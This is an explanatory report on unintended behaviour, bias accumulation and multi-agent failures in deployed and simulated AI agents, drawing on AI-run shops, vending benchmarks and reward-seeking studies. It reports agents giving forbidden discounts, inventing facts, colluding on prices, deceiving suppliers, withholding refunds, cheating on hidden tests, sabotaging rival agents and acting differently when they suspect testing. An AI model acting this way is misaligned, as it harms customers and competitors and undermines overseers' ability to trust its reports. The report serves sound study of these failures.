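# Unintended behaviour and slow bias accumulation in deployed AI agents

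## What counts as unintended behaviour and as accumulated bias

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human approval. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and a few have let them run small businesses. Unintended behaviour is a pattern of actions that an agent's designers neither specified nor expected. Bias, in the statistical sense, is an error in the same direction each time, and it accumulates when an agent repeats it until the total effect is large. The two often occur together because people rarely look for a small error that nobody planned.

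Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes an early example. For about a month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit, but it granted discounts when customers asked for them. It gave one person a discount code, lowered the price for another who cited somebody else's code, and occasionally gave away a bag of chips. A human shopkeeper might do any one of these things for goodwill. But the agent also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers by one employee's estimate. After that employee pointed this out, the agent announced that it would drop discount codes.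 Within days it was offering them again, and the shop lost money.

The shop's value fell most steeply after the agent made a large purchase of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anyone who compared the two prices would have seen that mistake. The discounts are harder to catch. If the agent kept giving them for a year, a reviewer who looked at one sale at a time could approve every sale and still find the annual total badly wrong.

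### The agent and its deployment

Researchers do not agree on what makes a system an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses a model's control over its own process and tools. They treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's classic textbook definition, cited in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, is much stricter and requires a large language model that keeps a persistent state, makes multi-step plans, calls on external tools and acts without approval for each step.

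A definition of an agent based on goal, steps and limited approval falls between the two. It excludes a chatbot that only answers questions but includes a pricing program that learns by trial and error without a language model. A hiring program that only scores applications is not an agent, but it becomes part of one when a system uses the score to reject applicants without a recruiter's review.

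*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents built on language models as working in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it as new text.

A deployment is the live use of an agent, including its prompt, memory, tools, data feeds and any other agents it deals with. In the Anthropic shop, the prompt described the model as the owner of a vending machine who would go bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, email requests and change the checkout prices. It kept notes because the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at one time.

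Any of these parts can produce a failure that the model would not show without them. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed to an agent running on Google's Gemini. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins, as well as 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that this happened because old orders had dropped out of the context window, leaving the agent with no record of them.

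According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), the agent running its shop was moved to newer Claude models, could now always see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic ranks the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. But because the model and the deployment changed together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better model.

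### Bugs, misuse and attacks

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define behaviour as the entire set of a system's actions. They group unintended behaviour with unexpected and unrequired behaviour, and label all of it negative. That label is too broad, because the shop agent, after a suggestion from an employee, announced a pre-order service called "Custom Concierge", which nobody had designed and which did no evident harm. Misalignment is a separate concept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. Its example, a chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, was both misaligned and unintended, whereas the pre-order service was only unintended.

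A software bug is a failure of code to do what its specification requires. A checkout that drops a decimal point has a bug, and a programmer can find the line and fix it. When the shop agent gave away its margin, the fault lay in the prices the agent had set, which the checkout charged correctly. Such faults arise in what Reid and colleagues call the "specification-execution gap", the difference between what a person meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it at runtime. For example, an instruction to make a profit leaves the agent to decide much about discounts.

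Misuse and attack involve a person who wants something the developer does not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and limits "misuse" to cases where a user deliberately causes harm against the developer's wishes. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) also counts accidental misuse. The narrower usage is better for separating causes, since the agent may contribute as much as a well-meaning user to an accident between them. An attack is deliberate interference that turns an agent against its operator, for instance through instructions hidden in text that the agent will read.

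Real cases mix these categories, and DeepMind says the same of its own categories. Anthropic's employees were trying to make the shop agent misbehave, which resembles an attack, but Anthropic also thought the agent was far too willing to grant ordinary requests. One workable test is whether the behaviour would remain without the hostile intent. The shop agent would probably still give discounts to anyone who asked. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that *Wall Street Journal* reporters "systematically manipulated" a vending agent into giving away its entire stock, which it probably would not have done without that intent.

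### Two meanings of "emergent"

Emergent behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from the interaction of parts and cannot be found in any one part. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) illustrates emergence in general with a termite colony, which builds a mound proficiently even though a single termite may be incapable of building one. The paper distinguishes emergence from "mere accumulations". If a thousand shop agents each undercharge by 1%, they may lose a lot of money together, but this is accumulation because examining a single agent would reveal the whole fault.

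To establish emergence, an investigator has to look at the parts separately as well as together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) argues that telling a genuine collective from a mere aggregate of agents requires a measure of synergy, roughly the information about an outcome that the agents carry jointly and that none carries alone. In the second phase of the Anthropic shop, for example, Anthropic added a second agent as manager, and its staff sometimes woke to find that the two had exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Without a trial of one agent on its own, this behaviour can't be attributed to their interaction, because both agents ran on the same model and the tendency could just as well belong to the model.

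In writing about language models, "emergent" more often describes an ability. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the most used definition is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Some of these jumps look gradual when researchers score the answers on a finer scale. Krakauer and colleagues argue that neither suddenness nor surprise amounts to emergence as complexity scientists understand it. They ask for a new, simpler description of the whole that still predicts what it will do, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. Knowing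 that a larger model has an ability that smaller ones lack does little to predict what several agents will do to one another.

### Bias in people, prices and quantities

The error in a decision is the difference between what the agent did and what it should have done. Random errors fall on both sides and largely cancel over many decisions, while bias is the error that remains in the average. The agent at the Stockholm café made errors that look like both kinds. It ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order on others, but its errors with gloves and napkins were all towards excess. A run of errors in one direction suggests bias, though a handful of orders cannot prove it.

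In hiring, bias between groups appears as a difference in selection rates that relevant qualifications do not explain. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage. Bias in prices means consistently charging above or below some proper price, and bias in quantities means consistently ordering or holding too much or too little.

All of this requires a benchmark, and some benchmarks are harder to find than others. For quantities, the unused gloves on the shelf provide one. For prices, somebody has to choose among the price that covers cost, the price that earns the owner the most and the price that competition would produce. Hiring is the hardest case because the benchmark is who would have done the job well, and an employer seldom learns that about the people it turned away.

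A measure can also be too narrow. After the manager agent arrived in Anthropic's shop, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled over the same period. Tracking discounts alone would have made the problem look solved, when some of the generosity had shifted to refunds and credits.

### Accumulation and amplification

Accumulation means that the total effect of a bias grows over time, whether or not the bias itself grows. Amplification means that the bias grows from one round of decisions to the next. Suppose a shop sells goods worth $10,000 a week at list price, and its agent discounts them by 2 percentage points more than it should. The total amount wrongly given away accumulates even if this excess never changes. If the agent treats its past discounts as precedents and the excess grows by a twentieth each week, the bias is also amplified.

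| Week | Constant bias: lost that week | Constant bias: total lost | Growing bias: lost that week | Growing bias: total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $200 | $800 | $232 | $862 |
| 26 | $200 | $5,200 | $677 | $10,223 |
| 52 | $200 | $10,400 | $2,408 | $46,571 |

The totals differ by $62 after a month, which ordinary variation in sales would hide, but after a year one total is more than four times the other.

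To show accumulation, an auditor needs one good measurement of the bias and a count of the decisions that share it. To show amplification, the auditor has to measure the bias repeatedly on comparable cases and find that it has risen. A growing total is not evidence of amplification, because the total also grows when the bias stays constant. The agent in the Anthropic shop went back to giving discounts after saying it would stop, which is evidence of persistence, but the published account does not establish that the discounts grew from week to week.

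Constant bias and amplification also need different remedies. A constant correction, such as a minimum price, can fix a constant bias. Amplification often comes from a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the inputs it later receives or learns from. If the shop agent treats its old discounts as precedents, the discount can start growing again after it is reset to zero, unless somebody also removes the precedents.

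### Borderline cases

An owner might tell an agent to maximise profit, and the agent might end up fixing prices with a rival's agent. The owner asked for profit but did not specify this way of getting it, so the price fixing is unintended if the owner did not foresee it. An owner who deploys an agent knowing that such agents tend to fix prices has a much weaker claim to surprise. Reid and colleagues distinguish explicit collusion, in which agents communicate openly about strategy, from tacit collusion, in which they converge by observing each other's actions. Tacit collusion is the better candidate for emergence, since prices stay high only because each seller responds to the other. Whether there is a bias depends on the benchmark. The agent may be charging a supracompetitive price, one above the level that competing sellers would reach if each responded only to its immediate interest. The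 price is then too high on every sale relative to that level, but there may be no error relative to the owner's profit.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program modelled on its past admissions, which shut out as many as 60 women and ethnic-minority applicants a year between 1982 and 1986. A program that copied the old decisions exactly would pass an accuracy test based on them, but judged against the applicants' merits, it would carry all of the old bias between groups. That bias accumulates because each year adds to the total number of rejected applicants, but it does not amplify, because the gap between groups stays where the human selectors left it. If the designers thought the old decisions were fair, the gap was also unintended, even though no code malfunctioned.

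An agent's bias can also grow when its behaviour stays the same but its environment changes. Suppose an agent orders 100 loaves a day for a café that sells 100, and daily sales then fall by two loaves every month. After a year the café is throwing away 24 loaves a day, but a comparison with the baseline, the fixed record of earlier or approved behaviour, shows no change. This is drift, a gradual change away from an earlier baseline, in the data the agent receives, not in its behaviour. It is also amplification by the definition above, since the bias grows from month to month, but it involves no feedback loop, so rising bias does not prove that a loop exists. The repair is to update the order, and only a check against actual sales would reveal the need for it.

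### Three grades of evidence

Evidence about these failures comes from live use, from experiments with real models, and from mathematical or simulated models. In live use, an agent's decisions affect people or money outside a test. The Anthropic shop qualifies, even though Anthropic set it up as an experiment. Live cases show that a failure happens, but they seldom isolate its cause. Slashdot, quoting SFGate, reports that an AI-run store in San Francisco went from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months. Its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, so the loss doesn't measure bias in its prices. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Andon Labs gave three of the newest models five businesses each, and that all fifteen lost money. The best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business. Current agents evidently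 still struggle to run a business unaided, but 77 hours is too short to reveal slow accumulation.

Experiments with real models place them in an artificial setting, where researchers can repeat a run and change one thing at a time. This supports firmer claims about causes but makes the experiments less realistic. Andon Labs had tested models on a simulated vending business before the office shop opened, and Anthropic said such simulations "only get you so far".

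Mathematical and simulated models replace the AI system with equations or simple programs. They can show that a result follows from stated assumptions, such as a given rate of feedback, but not whether any deployed agent meets those assumptions. Written scenarios, like those Darius and colleagues construct for power grids and social welfare, are weaker evidence still, because they only identify possibilities to test.

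Some grades have more evidence than others. Reid and colleagues consulted industry up to mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely build systems of explicitly connected agents, except for coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents. Evidence from live use of emergent behaviour among modern agents is therefore scarce, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls its own discussion of emergent behaviour "necessarily quite speculative".

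## Why a single agent departs from what its designers intended

Organisations still rarely connect agents to one another, so an account of what goes wrong has to start with a single agent. An agent may depart from what its designers intended because its goal leaves out constraints that people take for granted, because its training rewarded something close to the intended aim rather than the aim itself, or because it meets a situation that no test covered. These causes often combine, and businesses run by AI agents, both real and simulated, provide examples of each.

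### Goals that leave something out

An owner who tells an agent to make a profit states one goal and leaves out everything else they care about. A human manager fills in the rest from law, custom and fear of losing the job. An agent ranks its options by the stated goal, and an unstated constraint can affect its choice only through what the model learned in training.

Suppose the owner cares about profit minus harm, P − H, but tells the agent to maximise P. As long as the most profitable action is harmless, both aims lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices once a harmful action is more profitable, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one. If a customer wants $3 back for a faulty snack, paying lowers the agent's balance by $3, while ignoring the email costs nothing unless the customer stops buying or somebody imposes a penalty. According to TechRepublic's *Claude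 Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reasoned in a simulated vending business that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) without a clear penalty.

An owner can add constraints one at a time. For example, Anthropic told its shop agent that the inventory held about 30 of each product and that it should not order far more than that. Such a constraint only helps with a problem somebody has foreseen, and the agent may not follow it, because the model also has tendencies from training.

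### Training that rewards something close to the aim

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can only score what it can check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. Wherever the grader is right, a model that does what its developers want earns the same scores as one that does whatever the grader rewards, so the developers cannot tell from the scores which one they have trained.

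In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that give the copies opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Neither style is more correct, so the copies' coding habits show whether the model follows the grader's preferences or the users'.

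The invented documents avoid two problems. A capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may suspect a test and act accordingly. And when the researchers changed only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing, which is why the documents set two parties against each other. The result is a gap in log-odds:

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

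Here p₁ is the share of answers with a given feature when the grader supposedly wants it, and p₂ is the share when the grader supposedly wants the opposite. A positive gap means the model's answers shift toward what the grader supposedly wants. To test the method, the researchers trained models to please one known party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

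They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

In a harder test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap in log-odds is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any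 invented documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The notable change was the drop to 9% when it believed that honesty would score well.

These checkpoints are not the o3 that the public used, and the tests cover only coding settings. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. One failed replication on another model does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

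More recent models provide related evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Højmark and colleagues also link cheating to reward-seeking. The average shift towards the grader's wishes was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

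In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues examine why such a trait would spread during training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

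Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task in equal amounts. A trick that works for one kind is reinforced in a hundredth of the training. The habit of asking what the grader will check can be rewarded in all 100, so it may overtake the tricks even if it starts out much rarer than any of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to show that such reward-seeking can start from a very low level and still dominate if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, roughly according to a power law. That result depends on the toy model's assumptions, whereas the o3 measurements come from a real training run.

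Good traits can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial behaviour, in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover, and the gains held up when testers tried to undo them. So the outcome depends heavily on what the grader rewards, and if the grader can be fooled, training will reward behaviour that fools it.

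### Situations the tests never covered

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a reward that was right in every training case. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent performs competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues also mention a program for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

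More tests with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed that the game-playing agent had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, because both behaviours give the same results there. To find the problem, the developers would have had to think of moving the coin. For an agent that deals with the public, there is no clear limit to the conditions developers might have to think of testing.

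### Agents in charge of real shops

Anthropic's shop agent, Claudius, was a chatbot model doing a shopkeeper's job. Over the month, it lost money on discounts and on tungsten cubes, which Anthropic says mischievous employees goaded it into selling at a loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The goal of making a profit was clear enough, and it gave the agent no reason to claim to be human. The discounts look like a habit of pleasing people that the model learned in training, and the claim to be human looks like a response to a situation that nobody had tested. Compulsory checks in a later phase supplied some of the missing constraints.

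Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. Six models had run the machines, which served more than 500 customers and took in over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff intervened regularly. The company found all of the agents very sycophantic, or too eager to please, and says it is often obvious that developers trained the models to be helpful chatbots rather than to run a business. Agents gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. One set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

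The most expensive episode involved Claude 4 Sonnet and a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer offered $1,000 for store credit, then talked the agent into issuing $50,000 of credit for that price. Moments later the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, which Andon counts as a loss of $49,000. The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later estimated that it had promised about $493,000 worth of goods for $40 in revenue. When asked whether any of this was viable, it sought guidance from Andon and cancelled orders.

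A customer had also asked this agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and Andon noticed that it seemed to focus far more on raising those scores than on making money. The agent had taken on a new target during live deployment at one customer's request. Reminding agents of the profit goal helped counteract the stream of requests.

Agents also invented facts. An agent running on GPT-5 told an Andon employee that it used an internal script to fill Amazon shopping carts. No such script existed, but when the employee pressed the point, the agent gave it a name and listed its inputs. Another agent, when asked who made sure prices were fair, made up a pricing team of four people with full names. In practically all the deception Andon saw, an agent fabricated something to satisfy the person it was talking to. Andon saw no agent refuse maintenance or resist being shut down.

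These are live cases with real customers, but the customers are unusual. People at AI companies enjoy trying to trick a vending machine, and Andon reports several attempts a day at every site. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a similar case at the *Wall Street Journal*, where one agent ran a newsroom kiosk with $1,000 while a second acted as chief executive. The kiosk went out of business after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Such failures could be much less common among ordinary customers.

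### Simulated shops and what the agents did to win

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays daily fees. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can arrive late and customers demand refunds. Only the final account balance counts towards the score. The research organisation Epoch AI cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average.

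In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. Customers almost always buy from the cheapest machine. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the July 2026 trial, in which each model knew that its rivals were AI models but saw them only under human names. The models could also write to their "management", which always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

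| Model | Report, 2026 | Average balance after a year alone | Arena rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | just over $8,000 | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
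| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 |

Each average comes from five or six runs, and results vary a lot between runs. Opus 5's average is uncertain by about $2,100 either way, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be partly luck.

Price fixing appears in most of these trials. Opus 4.6 got all three rivals to agree to raise bottled water to $3, and praised itself for the result. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model in the table fixed prices less often. In one run, that model considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its core drinks prices by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against a rival that broke the agreed price.

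Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but it also coordinated more than twice as often per email.

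By July the models were cheating one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost each of them $1.50, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to nothing overnight. Giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to win nearly every customer is very profitable if nobody punishes it. Сизов adds that Opus 5 complained to Sol but declined to report it, saying the move was competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it. Overall, though, Opus 5 broke the most truces, with 11 to Sol's two and Kimi K3's one, according to Andon's count in TechRepublic.

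Some of the models also lied to suppliers. According to Claude World, a website that summarised Andon's findings, Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier it was a loyal, exclusive customer when it had been ordering from others. Andon found no such deception by Opus 4.8, but that model accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. The lying returned with Fable 5, which invented a competing distributor with a lower quote, and Opus 5 also invented rival quotes.

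Opus 4.6 lied to customers about having paid their refunds. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 made no false promises about refunds but ignored complaints that deserved one. It paid out $8.54 in total over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that all three newer models deceived suppliers, though none colluded. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

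The simulated shopkeepers gave customers too little, while the live ones had given too much away. The models differ, since the live machines mostly ran on models from 2025, but the customers differ too. The live agents chatted with customers who flattered and pestered them, which is similar to the setting where chatbots learn to please. In the simulation, a refund request was just another email, and an agent scored better by ignoring it.

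### Good results can hide improper conduct

In these trials, the agent was instructed to make money. It took part in cartels and used false quotes without being told to, even though it recognised that such conduct was improper. A test that measures only success at the task will therefore not reveal this conduct.

The emails and prices on record are strong evidence of what the agents did, but it is less clear whether they knew it was wrong. Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, then moved towards similar arrangements. But Opus 4.8 had convinced itself that the simulation's rules permitted coordination, which is closer to a convenient mistake than a knowing breach. The evidence of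 what they knew comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not match what drives their choices.

The conclusion about testing holds even if the agents did not know their conduct was wrong. A dollar withheld from a customer raises the final balance as much as a dollar earned, so the score cannot distinguish between them. A reader cannot infer an agent's conduct from its leaderboard rank either. Opus 5 set a record while breaking 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena despite paying its refunds, and the comparatively honest Opus 4.8 did badly. What the agents knew does matter for choosing a remedy, because reminding an agent that cartels are illegal will do little if it can already cite the Sherman Act.

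Direct tests of conduct can also give conflicting results. TechFeed points out that five days before Andon published its results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

One objection is that the prompt rewarded only profit, so the models were just playing the game, as poker players do when they bluff, and were not being dishonest. The objection has some merit. After the first few reports, Andon had reason to expect cartels, though a shop owner who gave an agent the same instruction might be surprised. The natural remedy is to add the missing rules to the prompt. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But it is risky to rely on this alone, since the live vending machines gave discounts that their instructions forbade.

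Critics can also point out that no authority, including management, enforced any rule, and that ignoring a refund carried no clear penalty. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 rejected an unethical move, it usually did so to avoid the consequences. In one case it judged collusion "risky and probably against the rules" and skipped it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gain. If the risk of penalties is what restrains the newer models, enforcement should improve their conduct, and a company with lax oversight should expect behaviour like that in the simulation. This fits the finding that late o3 checkpoints were honest mainly when they believed honesty would score well, although nobody has shown that the same mechanism is at work in the vending trials.

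Fable 5 did have limits, since it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to make it. Andon speculates that the model avoids actions that are easy to detect more than actions that are harmful.

Many of the models also knew that they were in a simulation, and some used this as an excuse. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. This awareness can also spoil a run in other ways. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details of the benchmark's paper and suspected that failing suppliers and unhappy customers were test questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. The behaviour of a model that keeps wondering whether it is being tested is a poor guide to how a model without that suspicion would act, which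 is a separate problem from how well simulated trials predict live conduct in general.

Finally, misbehaviour rose and fell from one version to the next. Deception largely disappeared with Opus 4.8 and returned with Fable 5 two weeks later. Collusion was common in July but absent from the three models tested in September. This counts against the ideas that more capable models inevitably behave worse and that developers have a reliable fix, though some of the variation may be noise because each model had only a handful of runs. An owner who has seen one version behave well for months has little reason to assume that the next will too.

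## Behaviour that appears only when agents interact

An agent that behaves acceptably alone can still contribute to a bad outcome when it interacts with other agents. Testing each agent separately therefore cannot rule out such outcomes, though this doesn't mean that groups usually behave worse than their members. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", and they apply this even when one organisation controls every agent.

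*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists three ways a group of agents can fail. One is miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but their actions do not fit together. In the paper's experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each copy followed the rules it had learned, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

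Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Fishing fleets that each catch all they can until the stock collapses are in conflict in this sense, even if they never meet. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when sellers' agents work together to keep prices high. According to the paper, miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating, but greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse.

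### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Much of the evidence on recent models comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). The experiments used Claude models from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to the newer Mythos 5, and all the agents in a group usually ran on the same model.

In one experiment, three agents each had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, without knowing at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Each agent could have finished its job alone without getting in anyone's way, but when they worked at the same time, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work, sometimes disguising who was responsible. This happened with every model tested.

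How the fight ended depended on the model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out, or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many truces the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. But the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, so a high truce rate does not mean the agents did little damage first.

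In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their dispute with a performance contest between the programming languages. In one of them, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

Anthropic based this experiment on behaviour it had seen in live use, though the figures all come from the experiment.

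### Agents that all make the same choice

Copies of one model tend to act alike in the same situation. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone is better off if nobody does, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time.

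The most extreme case involved a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Requesting slots this often might not hurt a lone agent, but it does serious harm when every agent does it.

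Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and not all run on Claude. They should still behave more alike than people would. The same concern arises when many employers use one hiring model. In a simulated market with three to eight sellers, similar agents colluded easily. Those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one matched each other's listed prices to the penny.

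### Too much trust and too little

Agents also have to decide which of their peers to believe. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from the contradictions, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

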